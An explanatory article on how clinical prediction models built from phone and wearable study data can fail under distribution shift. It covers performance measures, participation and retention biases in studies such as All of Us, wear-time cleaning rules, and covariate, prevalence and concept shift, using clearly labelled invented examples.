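# Mobile Health Studies and Distribution Shift in Clinical Prediction Models

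## Clinical prediction models and mobile health studies

A clinical prediction model uses measurements of a person to estimate the probability of a disease or health outcome. For decades researchers built these models mainly from clinic visits and hospital records. Many now build them from mobile health studies, which collect data through participants' phones, apps or wearable devices, mostly outside the clinic. The participants often differ from the people the model is later used on, so a model that predicted well in the study may predict badly in use. A distribution shift is a difference between these two groups in the joint distribution of predictors and outcomes.

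### What a model takes in and puts out

A clinical prediction model uses predictors, such as age, blood pressure, a symptom score or last week's step count, to estimate a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a person has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that they will develop it within a stated time. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) mentions T-MACS, a diagnostic model for heart attacks in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain, and QRISK, a prognostic model for cardiovascular disease over the next ten years.

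In logistic regression, the standard method for a yes-or-no outcome, the model is a formula that a patient person can work by hand. It multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score to a risk with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Take an invented model for depression:

s = −2 + 0.03 × (resting heart rate − 65) − 0.2 × (thousands of steps a day − 7)

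Someone with a resting heart rate of 75 who walks 3,000 steps a day has s = −0.9 and a predicted risk of 29%. For someone with a heart rate of 60 who walks 10,000 steps, s is −2.75 and the risk is 6%. Developing the model means finding the weights that best fit the study data. Random forests and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more complex structure, also learned from the data, which can capture patterns the sum would miss but is harder to understand. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) point out in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* that much of the apparent difference between the statistical and machine-learning traditions is vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call a predictor a "feature", an outcome a "label" and estimation "learning".

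### Prediction and causation

The weight of −0.2 on steps does not show that walking more would lower the risk of depression. Depression may keep people at home, in which case a low step count is a consequence of the illness but still a good predictor of it. As *Reflection on modern methods* explains, a coefficient can represent a causal effect, a spurious association or any mixture of the two.

Janse and colleagues give the example of an established equation that predicts kidney failure partly from the albumin-creatinine ratio, a measure of protein leaking into the urine. If a doctor lowers a patient's ratio and enters the new value, the new prediction is probably wrong. The equation was fitted to data from people who had the lower value without intervention, and they may differ from this patient in other ways. Lowering the ratio also takes time, during which risk keeps accumulating, and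 the ratio may not be a cause of kidney failure.

Krishnadas and colleagues argued that non-causal prediction models in psychiatry may be futile or even harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call that overstated because a model that identifies people at high risk is useful whenever some treatment is known to work on average, although choosing between treatments does require causal methods. That seems right, but they also note that a standard model predicts risk under the treatment patterns in its development data, so its predictions carry over only to places with similar patterns. More generally, a predictor that works because it is correlated with something else stops working when that correlation disappears.

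### What phones and watches record

Ecological momentary assessment means asking people repeatedly, in daily life, about symptoms, mood or behaviour at or near the moment they occur. Choi (2024), in *Utilizing ecological momentary assessment in nursing research*, traces the idea to work on "experience sampling" by Larson and Csikszentmihalyi in 1983 and the present name to Stone and Shiffman in 1994. Usually a phone prompts participants at fixed or random times, but in some designs they start a report when something happens, such as a craving for a cigarette. The main advantage is that people don't have to recall their week from memory. A phone also records the time of each answer, whereas participants with paper diaries could fill in all their entries near the end of a study to collect the full payment, according to *The Healthy Environments and Active Living for Translational Health (HEALTH)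 Platform*.

Passive sensing requires no such effort, because the phone logs location, movement, calls, screen use or sound while its owner goes about the day. Terminology varies, and *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* counts passive sensing as a form of momentary assessment. According to *Human-centred artificial intelligence for mobile health sensing* (Dang, Spathis and colleagues, 2023), researchers usually clean the signal, cut it into segments, reduce each segment to features and fit a model to the features.

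Researchers make different choices at each step of processing sensor data. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of people with diagnosed mental disorders in *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*. One study discarded heart rates outside 25 to 250 beats a minute. Another counted location points within 40 metres of each other as one place. Time windows ran from 2.5 seconds for motion signals to 14 days for social behaviour. Two studies that report "time at home" can therefore be measuring somewhat different quantities. The most common features were heart rate (28 of the 42 studies), an index of movement (25), step count (17), total sleep time (14) and the number of calls (13). Half the studies had about 60 participants or fewer, and only six reported what proportion of their data was missing.

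Wearables usually measure heart rate by photoplethysmography, in which a lamp shines into the skin and a detector measures the light that comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood through the tissue and changes how much light it absorbs, so the reading rises and falls with the pulse. *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis* gives typical rates of 21 to 64 readings a second. Software then filters out slow drift and fast noise and derives heart rate and rhythm from the remaining signal. Step counts come from a motion sensor, and sleep time is estimated from movement and pulse. All of these measurements are indirect. Charlton, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, list movement as a major source of noise and skin type as a concern for fairness.

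Developing a model also requires data on who was actually ill. Dang and colleagues observe that good labels are expensive and that researchers still rely mostly on self-reports and surveys. In many studies, "depressed" therefore means a score above some cut-off on a questionnaire. Song, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices*, found that 21 of the 28 original studies that reported device ownership used participants' own devices. A study open only to people who already own the required phone or wearable is called a bring-your-own-device study.

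### Measuring performance on 1,000 people

Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 people one of four risks, and interviews then establish who is ill. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | People | Ill | Well | Flagged at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 | no |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 | no |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | yes |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 200 |

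Discrimination is how well the model ranks ill people above well ones. Pairing each of the 100 ill people with each of the 900 well people gives 90,000 pairs. The ill person has the higher predicted risk in 73,325 pairs, and the two tie in another 11,350, which count half. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c statistic, is therefore (73,325 + 11,350 / 2) / 90,000 = 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No fixed value counts as good. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors and 0.6 high where prediction is harder.

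Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is perfect here, so exactly 30 of the 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% are ill. If every predicted risk is halved, the ranking is the same and the AUROC stays at 0.88, but the predicted number of ill people falls to 50 when the actual number is 100. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing its risks by 100 does not change the AUROC, but following the model would then keep even women at extremely high risk from having the surgery they need.

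To act on a risk, a doctor needs a threshold. A threshold of 20% amounts to accepting up to four false alarms for each ill person found. In the table the model then flags 200 people, of whom 80 are ill and 120 well. It misses 20 ill people and correctly clears 780 well ones. The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
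- Specificity is the share of well people whom it clears: 780 of 900, or 87%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity: 0.83.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 120 + 20), or 0.53.

With the halved risks, only the people in the last row are above the same threshold, and sensitivity drops to 50%. The AUROC does not reflect this effect of poor calibration.

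Plain accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is 86% here, but classifying everyone as healthy would give 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, since that useless rule gets only 0.5.

F1 is more contentious. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on performance measures in medical imaging, strongly prefers it to accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease, because its formula leaves out true negatives, the well people whom the model classifies correctly. Van Calster and colleagues consider that omission a defect and add that F1 changes if the labels are swapped. If "well" is counted as the event, the same classifications in the table score 0.92. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compared tests in a cancer scenario, where a missed case can be fatal. F1 was higher for a test with greater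 specificity, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one. Net benefit is the share of people who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the second share weighted by the odds at the threshold. For the table that is 0.08 − 0.12 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.05, against zero for flagging nobody and −0.125 for flagging everybody. For decisions about patients the critics seem to have the better argument, but machine-learning papers report F1 so often that readers need to be able to interpret it.

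### Populations and kinds of validation

A model's study population is the people whose data went into it. Its target population is the people its developers intend it for, and its deployment population is the people it is used on. The target and deployment populations can differ. EuroSCORE, for example, estimates the risk of dying in hospital after major cardiac surgery, and researchers have since examined whether it works for other heart procedures. Similarly, a watch maker might design a model for people over 65 and then ship it on every watch.

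Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the study that produced it. In five-fold cross-validation, for example, researchers divide the data into five parts, develop the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. In mobile health studies, each person contributes many measurements, so it matters whether researchers hold out single measurements (a record-wise split) or whole people (a participant-wise split). The term "validation data" can mislead, because in machine learning it often means a portion of the development data, while the independent data are called "test data".

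External validation tests the finished model on people from a different study, place or period. Only one of the 42 passive-sensing studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed did this. Local validation tests the model, once or repeatedly, on the population in which it will be used. Sperrin and colleagues argue for something close to this, which they call "targeted validation". For example, T-MACS came from one Manchester hospital, and its developers tested it in others nearby. Those tests are good evidence of how it performs in Manchester but are of limited value to a hospital in London. A further test in Australia and New Zealand would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney but would provide little evidence about either English city. Sperrin and colleagues therefore object to calling any model simply "valid", because a model can only be valid for a given population and setting.

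External validation is therefore not always the stronger test. Careful internal validation may be enough if the study population is large and already represents the target population, while external validation on a dataset chosen for convenience can mislead. Volunteers who own a smartwatch often do not represent the target population.

### The central question

The Framingham risk score, a cardiovascular model, was built on data from residents of a Massachusetts town. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence was recommending it when Collins and Altman tested it on British patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score overestimated risk in men of all ages and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds of the time.

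*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the core condition for a study result to hold in use. A model with predictors X and outcome Y fails to generalise when its estimate of the probability of Y given X differs from the true probability in the new population. If the two agree, the predicted risks are correct there too.

Even then, the study's other figures may not hold in a new group. If the invented model is used only on the 200 people it flagged, perhaps because a clinic sees nobody else, every predicted risk is still exactly right, but the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.60 because the easy comparisons with low-risk people are gone. The AUROC depends on both the model and the group of people. Whether it carries over to a new group depends on changes in the mix of people (covariate shift), the share who are ill (prevalence shift), the risk at each predictor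 value (concept shift) and the way devices and questionnaires record all of these (measurement shift).

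## Who takes part in mobile health studies, and who stays

A person's data reach a mobile health dataset only if the person owns or accepts a suitable device, agrees to join, keeps taking part and wears the device, and the data then satisfy the researchers' cleaning rules. At each step some groups are lost more often than others, and these differences multiply. If one group is 20% less likely than everybody else to pass each of the five steps, its members are about a third as likely to appear in the final data (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

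### Representative of whom, and in what

A study population is representative of a target population, for a given set of variables, if those variables have the same joint distribution in both, apart from chance differences. Calling a study "representative" therefore means little without naming the target and the variables. All of Us is a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health that aims to enrol at least a million people. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* compared participants who shared data from a Fitbit, a brand of fitness tracker, with the programme's wider group of people with health records. The two groups did not differ in age or body mass index, but the Fitbit group had larger shares of women and drinkers, and a smaller share of people who identified as Black or Hispanic. The wider group also consists of volunteers,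 so even a perfect match with it would not make the Fitbit group representative of Americans.

The definition refers to the joint distribution because matching each variable separately is not enough. Suppose that half the target population are women, half are over 60, and age and sex are unrelated. A study with equal numbers of older men and younger women would match both percentages but include no older women.

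Unmeasured variables are harder to deal with. Someone who wears a tracker and volunteers for research may care more about health than a neighbour of the same age, sex and income. The standard remedy is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. If everyone drawn took part, the weighted sample would match the population, apart from chance differences, even in variables that nobody measured. Few mobile health studies do this; most advertise an app and accept whoever downloads it.

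### Owning a device

*The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 20% to 45% of Americans own a commercial wearable. Ownership is growing, but a survey by the digital-health firm Rock Health found that owners were typically healthier and wealthier, as Olsen (2026) reports in *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices*. This suggests that the people with the most to gain from monitoring are the least likely to have a device. A bring-your-own-device study therefore recruits from a pool already skewed toward healthier, wealthier people.

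Data from All of Us show the size of the bias unusually directly. At first the programme accepted Fitbit data only from people who already had a Fitbit. From 2021 it also gave free Fitbits to invited participants, recruiting them on a large scale from spring 2023. The table compares the two groups and combines some of the published categories.

| | Own Fitbit | Fitbit from the programme |
|---|---|---|
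| Participants | 32,035 | 22,474 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.4% | 10.9% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% |
| Household income below $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Median steps a day | 6,867 | 5,797 |

Age explains little of the difference in steps. The recipients were older, but the owners walked more in every age band. Weighting the owners' median for each band by the recipients' age mix lowers the owners' typical count by only about 180 steps, out of a gap of 1,070.

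The invented depression formula of the previous section subtracts 0.2 from the score for every thousand daily steps, so walking 1,070 fewer steps a day would raise a predicted risk from 29% to 33%. The higher estimate is better if the recipients walk less because more of them are depressed, but not if the reason is arthritis, because the formula would then count an effect of arthritis as a sign of depression. The recipients more often reported serious trouble with walking and also with concentrating or remembering, which gives some support to both explanations.

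The programme invited the recipients partly to reach groups that research had neglected, so they are not a random sample of people without a Fitbit. The table shows that owners differ a good deal from this deliberately broad group, but the gap between owners and non-owners nationwide could be smaller or larger.

The income bias almost disappears in a cruder comparison by area. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* found a Fitbit record for 52,860 of 633,547 All of Us participants, or 8.3%. The median household income was $65,999 in the areas where these participants lived and $64,848 in the areas where the others lived. These figures are averages over large areas that share the first three digits of a postcode, so they hide most of the differences between individuals. The count probably also includes the free devices, which went disproportionately to poorer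 people. A research team that checks its participants' incomes only by postcode could wrongly conclude that its sample is balanced.

### Joining and staying

*Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) pooled app-usage records of 109,914 people from eight American studies conducted between 2014 and 2019, on conditions that included asthma, depression, heart disease and Parkinson's disease. In the median study, 65% of participants were between 17 and 39 years old and only 6% were 60 or over. Three quarters were non-Hispanic white. Hispanic people were underrepresented by 8.1 percentage points relative to the 2010 census, and Black people by 9.2 points.

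The share of women varied with the subject of the study. Women made up 19% of participants in My Heart Counts, a study of cardiovascular health, 29% in a sleep apnoea study and 76% in a study of antidepressants. Heart disease and sleep apnoea are both common in women, so the low shares in the first two studies reflect who downloads such an app more than who has the disease.

Researchers can correct a known imbalance by weighting. Black participants made up 3.45% of the median study and about 12.65% of the census population, so each of them would get a weight of 12.65 / 3.45, or about 3.7, and everyone else a weight of about 0.9. Weighting makes estimates less precise. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. With these weights, 1,000 participants carry about as much information as 800 from a balanced sample. Weighting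 also assumes that the 35 Black participants among the 1,000 resemble the Black people who did not join, and it cannot correct for a group with no participants.

Most participants left soon after joining. Over the first 12 weeks, the median time in a study was 5.5 days, and participants did the study's tasks on only two of them. This is the median of eight study medians, which ranged from 2 to 26 days, so a study of 605 people counts as much as one of 42,704. More than half of all participants were in the two studies with a median of two days, so the typical person probably stayed for less than 5.5 days.

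Among people with Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis in two of the studies, those referred by their clinician stayed for a median of 44 days, against 4 days for those who found the study themselves. Referral cannot be assumed to explain the whole difference, because referrals were not random. Patients whose neurologist suggests an app already have a firm diagnosis and probably regular appointments. Referral may be the best way to keep participants, but it also fills the study with people who are already in specialist care. The evidence on payment is weaker still. The one study that paid participants had the longest median stay, 26 days, but it was also the only randomised trial among the eight.

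Retention also varied with health and age. People with the condition under study stayed for a median of 13 days and those without it for 6. People aged 60 or over stayed for 7 days, and those under 50 for two or three. Hispanic, Asian and Black participants were more common among the people who used the apps least. Many models learn from daily records, so people who stay longer supply more of the data. Someone who contributes on all 84 days of the 12 weeks supplies 42 times as many records as someone who leaves after two days. Counted by daily records, older people, white people and people with the condition therefore make up a larger share of the dataset than of the people who enrolled.

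These numbers are old, but ten more years of recruitment through an iPhone app did not give the My Heart Counts study a different kind of cohort, despite better apps and the spread of smartwatches. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released data that the study had collected from 2015 to the end of 2025. The median participant was 39 years old, 77.1% were male and 82.4% were white. The median contribution was 8 days, compared with the 9 days that Pratap and colleagues measured in the study's first months, though both figures include people who joined in 2015. About half of participants contributed less than a week, while 13.1% contributed at least a year.

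OpenMHC participants chose whether to share their data with Stanford University only or with qualified researchers worldwide, a step that other studies rarely report. The team may share data from 11,894 of the 16,993 users, and the public dataset contains only these. Anyone who develops a model on it is therefore using data from people who owned an iPhone, installed a heart study app and agreed to broad sharing.

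Attrition is a particular problem when it is related to the illness. Brighten, the study that paid its participants, tested apps for depression in two trials. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, found that 1,108 of its 2,201 participants answered no questionnaire after the first day's assessment. They were slightly more depressed at the start than the rest, averaging 14.4 against 13.9 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They were also more likely to have incomes below $20,000 (35% against 26%) and to be Hispanic (33% against 17%).

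Part of the ethnic difference may come from the design, because the second trial deliberately recruited Hispanic participants and something else about that trial could have led people to stop taking part. Only 32% of its participants answered anything after the start, compared with 66% in the first trial.

Hamitouche and colleagues also report that participants whose depression improved stayed longer, but this may not mean that recovery keeps people in a study. The researchers defined improvement as the change between a person's first and latest score, and scores generally fell over time, so people who stayed longer had more opportunity to count as improved. The difference in depression scores at the start does not have this problem, but it is small, at half a point on a 27-point scale. The measured differences in income and ethnicity are much larger.

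### Wearing the device, and the ten-hour rule

People who stay in a study still take the watch off to charge it, forget to wear it, or stop wearing it because of a rash. Researchers usually keep only days with at least ten hours of wear. The rule comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a representative American survey in which people wear a motion sensor for a week. It made sense there as a way to get a reliable picture of an ordinary day.

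Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, applied this rule to 11,901 All of Us participants who had their own Fitbits, and also required more than 100 and fewer than 45,000 steps a day. Together, these criteria removed 74.4% of days for people with major depression and 20.9% for people without it. As a result, the share of all days contributed by people with depression fell from about 12% to about 4%.

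The researchers estimated how long someone wore the Fitbit by counting the hours in which it recorded at least one step. Someone who wears it all day but moves about in only eight separate hours fails this rule. Inactivity is a common sign of depression, so the rule tends to delete the days on which the illness is most visible. iPhone data have the same problem. Apple's health database does not record when data are missing, so Schuetz and colleagues had to write their own rules to guess whether a person was inactive or had put the device down.

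Hurwitz and colleagues then estimated, in several ways, how many fewer steps a day people with depression take.

| Method | Share of days kept | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour rule | 72.8% | 999 steps a day |
| Keep every day, adjust for hours of wear | 100% | 796 steps a day |
| Steps per hour of wear | 78.8% | 55 steps an hour |
| Match days with equal hours of wear | 7.1% | 402 steps a day (not significant) |

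They favour methods that keep more days and present these as a way to rescue data, but the numbers only partly support this. Of the 181,668 days that the ten-hour rule removed, 141,688 had no recorded wear, and so no activity to rescue, and only about 40,000 held partial data. The estimate of 796 is also not obviously closer to the truth than 999. Wear is measured here as hours with steps, so adjusting for it also removes some of the real difference in activity. A sensor that detects skin contact would show which hours the device was worn.

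The size of the depression result also calls for some caution. The share of days on which people wore the Fitbit was about 60 percentage points lower among those diagnosed with major depression than among others, but only 6 points lower among those who reported depressive symptoms in a survey. Hurwitz and colleagues attribute the gap to greater severity among those with a diagnosis. A tenfold difference seems large for severity alone to explain, and the way the analysis counted possible days of wear may account for some of it. In both comparisons, though, the people with depression or depressive symptoms wore the device less.

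Cleaning rules can be much stricter than ten hours. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* required at least seven days with 20 hours of data each, and 82 of the 172 enrolled patients qualified. Those who did not were older (51 years on average, against 47), more often Hispanic (55% against 37%) and more often Spanish-speaking (63% against 43%). The two groups did not differ significantly in the symptoms they reported at the start. With so few patients, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but the rule seems to have selected on language and age more than on illness. The reasons for not wearing the device were forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with the technology.

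A hospital using a model cannot delete the patients who fail the rule its developers used to clean the data. It either gives those patients no prediction or runs the model on the kind of days the developers excluded. Performance measured on the cleaned data applies to neither case.

### The American Life in Realtime experiment

Researchers at the University of Southern California tried to remove the early sources of bias in their study, American Life in Realtime. They recruited participants from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel drawn from a random sample of postal addresses, and sent each one a Fitbit so that nobody had to own one already. The panel's consent form asked people to install two free apps on a smartphone or tablet within a week, wear the Fitbit at all times and answer very short surveys regularly. A help desk assisted anyone who had trouble. Later sources of bias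 remain, since people can still refuse to take part, drop out or not wear the Fitbit.

In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Chaturvedi and colleagues compared 1,038 people from American Life in Realtime, a probability sample, with 14,133 All of Us participants who had brought their own devices. They used wearable data from each group to develop a model that detects COVID-19 infection, then tested each model in both studies. The American Life in Realtime model performed about as well on the All of Us participants as it had in its own study. The All of Us model did well in its own study but considerably worse on the probability sample.

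Sample size cannot easily explain this, because the model built on data from almost fourteen times as many people failed to transfer. A small test group does make the results less certain. If 100 of 1,000 people in a test had been infected, an AUROC of 0.75 would be uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. Chance could therefore explain a slight drop but not a large one.

Labels are a more serious concern. A study can identify infections from survey answers, laboratory tests or medical records, and each source misses different people. Someone who tested positive at home and never told a doctor would count as infected in a survey but not in a hospital record. If the two studies identified infections differently, each model learned to predict something slightly different, which would explain part of the drop in performance. But that would normally hurt both models when each was tested on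 the other study's data, and only one got much worse. The model trained on the probability sample also performed well on that sample, which shows that its labels were predictable. Both results count against labels as the whole explanation.

The dates a study covers also affect its data. All of Us participants can donate their entire Fitbit history, and Patten and colleagues found that step counts in the programme vary by about 10% in either direction over the year. In March and April 2020, when step counts would normally rise, they fell, and sleep lengthened. If the infected days in a dataset cluster in winter or in a lockdown while the comparison days come from all seasons, a model could score well by recognising the season or the lockdown, and it would lose that advantage on data from another period. Vaccination and new variants may also have changed how an infection affects heart rate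 and activity. Differences in period could produce a one-sided failure, so they are a stronger rival explanation than labels.

The groups also differed in both recruitment and device ownership. One was a probability sample that received its devices, and the other was made up of volunteers who owned theirs, so the result does not show which difference mattered more. All of Us would allow a cleaner experiment, because its device owners and its recipients of free Fitbits have the same brand of tracker and the same kinds of health record. Researchers could develop a model on a sample of owners and test it on recipients from the same months. Without such a test, American Life in Realtime is good evidence that a large volunteer study can mislead model developers, but weaker evidence that the choice of participants was the reason.

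### Does an unrepresentative sample make a bad model?

The usual argument that it does can be set out in three steps:

1. The people in the study differ from the people on whom the model will be used in some characteristic, such as age or income.
2. People who differ in that characteristic have different risks even when their predictor values are the same.
3. The model therefore learns the risks of the people in the study and assigns wrong ones to the others.

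The evidence above establishes the difference in characteristics beyond reasonable doubt. The claim about risks is weaker because it is true in some cases and false in others. A watch that checks for an irregular heartbeat may work equally well for rich and poor people, because the irregularity looks the same in both. But a low step count may point to depression at 30 and to a bad hip at 80, so selection by age changes what the predictor means.

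Developers can often weaken the claim by adding the characteristic to the model. If age is one of the predictors, the model can learn that low step counts mean different things at different ages, provided that enough older people took part. In the median study in Pratap and colleagues' analysis, 6% of participants were aged 60 or over, which would be 60 people in a study of 1,000. If one in ten of them is depressed, the model must learn what depression looks like in older people from six cases. A larger study with the same proportions would supply more cases, but it would not help with characteristics that nobody recorded, such as an interest in one's own health.

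Even when the claim about risks is true, we cannot tell from the conclusion how wrong the predictions will be. A difference of one percentage point in risk may not matter to anyone, but a difference that moves many people across a treatment threshold matters a great deal.

Epidemiologists were debating whether study samples should be representative before smartwatches were common. In *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch argued that science seeks to learn how nature works, and that a representative sample is often a poor tool for doing so. Laboratory researchers choose mice that are as alike as possible, so that other differences don't obscure the effect under study. The same reasoning supports the classic study of smoking among British doctors, who differed from the general population in sex and class, although the finding about lung cancer held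 far beyond them. If an effect may differ by age, the best design recruits similar numbers at every age. A representative sample has many people of the most common ages and few of the rarest, and its overall average may not match the effect at any age.

Ebrahim and Davey Smith asked in the title of one of several replies published with the article whether researchers should "always deliberately be non-representative", and argued against this as a general rule. An important objection is that volunteering can distort associations as well as frequencies. If healthy habits and freedom from disease both make people more likely to join, the link between habit and disease can be different among participants than in the population. Rothman and his co-authors accepted from the start that some questions, such as how common a disease is, need representative samples.

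Clinical prediction models are largely like those surveys, because they estimate a probability for a person in a particular population, and that probability depends on how common the disease is there. The defence of the doctors' study therefore does not apply to them. That defence only required smoking to be harmful to everyone, and nobody relied on the study for the exact risk of a London bus driver. A model that predicts a risk of 8% for the driver when his true risk is 16% has failed, even if it ranks him correctly among his colleagues.

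Recruiting as many people over 75 as people in their thirties gives a model more data on older people than a sample that matches the population would. Because the researchers set the proportions, they can correct for them with weights. All of Us did something like this when it offered Fitbits to groups that rarely had them. An app that anyone can download also produces an unrepresentative sample, but the case for deliberate oversampling doesn't justify that imbalance, because the researchers didn't choose the proportions and don't know how likely any given person was to join.

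There is a stronger case for using a probability sample to test a model than to develop one. A thousand randomly chosen people are few for training a complex model, and a developer might reasonably prefer a hundred thousand volunteers. But testing on volunteers cannot show how well the model works for people who would never have volunteered. Of the designs discussed here, only a probability sample of the intended population can show this, and only to the extent that the people selected agree to take part and keep wearing the watch.

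## The kinds of distribution shift

A model can still be correct when study volunteers differ from the deployment population, depending on which part of the joint distribution of predictors and outcomes differs.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Let X stand for a person's predictor values and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for ill and Y = 0 for well. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the share of people with each combination of the two. Probability theory offers two ways to split it:

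P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the distribution of predictor values, and P(Y | X) is the risk of illness at each value, which a clinical prediction model estimates. P(Y) is the share of people who are ill, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of predictor values among ill people and among well people.

Suppose 1,000 people have a raised reading on some marker and 200 of them are ill, while another 1,000 have a normal reading and 100 of them are ill. People who are ill and have a raised reading make up 10% of the 2,000. We can get this figure by multiplying the share of people with a raised reading (50%) by their risk of illness (20%), or by multiplying the share of people who are ill (15%) by the fraction of them with a raised reading (two thirds).

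- In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- In a prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes.

These categories overlap. Bayes' rule gives the odds of illness at a predictor value x as

P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)]

A prevalence shift changes the overall odds of illness, P(Y=1) / P(Y=0), and therefore the risk at every predictor value, so strictly speaking it is a concept shift too. It has its own name because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A covariate shift usually changes the share of people who are ill as well. If 1,500 of the 2,000 people had raised readings, 350 would be ill instead of 300, with the risks unchanged. So a hospital with a higher prevalence than the study can't conclude from this alone that it faces a prevalence shift. Measurement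 shift, in which a device or questionnaire records the same state differently, can look like any of these three shifts.

### What each shift does to a model

The table below compares the kinds of shift, using the invented model that gave 1,000 people risks of 1%, 5%, 30% or 50%. Each cell gives the number of ill people among those who received that prediction.

| Predicted risk | Study | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift | Concept shift |
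|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 of 500 | 2 of 200 | 15 of 510 | 5 of 500 |
| 5% | 15 of 300 | 15 of 300 | 45 of 330 | 15 of 300 |
| 30% | 30 of 100 | 75 of 250 | 90 of 160 | 15 of 100 |
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 125 of 250 | 150 of 200 | 25 of 100 |
| Share ill | 10% | 22% | 25% | 6% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Under the covariate shift, more people have high-risk predictor values, and every predicted risk is still correct. Discrimination falls, as it did for the clinic that saw only the 200 flagged people. Discrimination would rise instead in a population with more people whose risk is near 0% or 100%. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves more generally, in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only P(X) changes, as long as the new population has no predictor values that were absent from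 the study.

Under the prevalence shift, there are three times as many ill people, but the distribution of predictor values among them is the same. The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity do not change, because they depend only on the distributions within the ill and within the well. The model is no longer calibrated, since 150 of the 200 people with a predicted risk of 50% are ill.

The concept shift in the table is a new treatment that halves the risk of everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The AUROC falls to 0.81, as it did under the covariate shift, but the predictions for the treated people are twice their actual risk. The AUROC alone therefore can't distinguish the model under the covariate shift, which is still exactly right, from the model under this concept shift, which needs replacing. Other concept shifts have other effects, and there is no general rule for which measure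 will get worse.

### Why a covariate shift alone can break a model

The guarantee for covariate shift applies to a model whose predicted risks are correct at every predictor value, and few models meet that condition. If a model's predictions are slightly wrong at some predictor values, a new population can consist mostly of people with those values.

Suppose the true risk of a disease is 4% at age 30, 6% at age 50 and 16% at age 70. Model developers fit a straight line to data from a study of 450 people aged 30, 450 aged 50 and 100 aged 70. The best line gives risks of about 3%, 8% and 12%. It looks fine on average, since it predicts the correct total of 61 cases among the 1,000 participants. But in a deployment population with 100 people aged 30, 450 aged 50 and 450 aged 70, it predicts 55 cases among the 70-year-olds when there are 72. The risk at each age has not changed. The line also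 underestimated risk at age 70 in the study, but the study had too few people of that age for the error to matter much.

Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters would make it match the truth. One remedy is importance weighting, which weights the participants to match the deployment population. With these weights the best line gives risks of 0.2%, 8% and 15%, which is much better at 70 and worse at 30. A model with a separate risk for each age would not need the weights, because it could match the true risk at every age.

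Theoretical results are consistent with the example. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that weighting matters when the true relation lies outside the family of models that the developers considered. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the family does contain the true relation, ordinary unweighted fitting is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, even though it uses no data from the new population.

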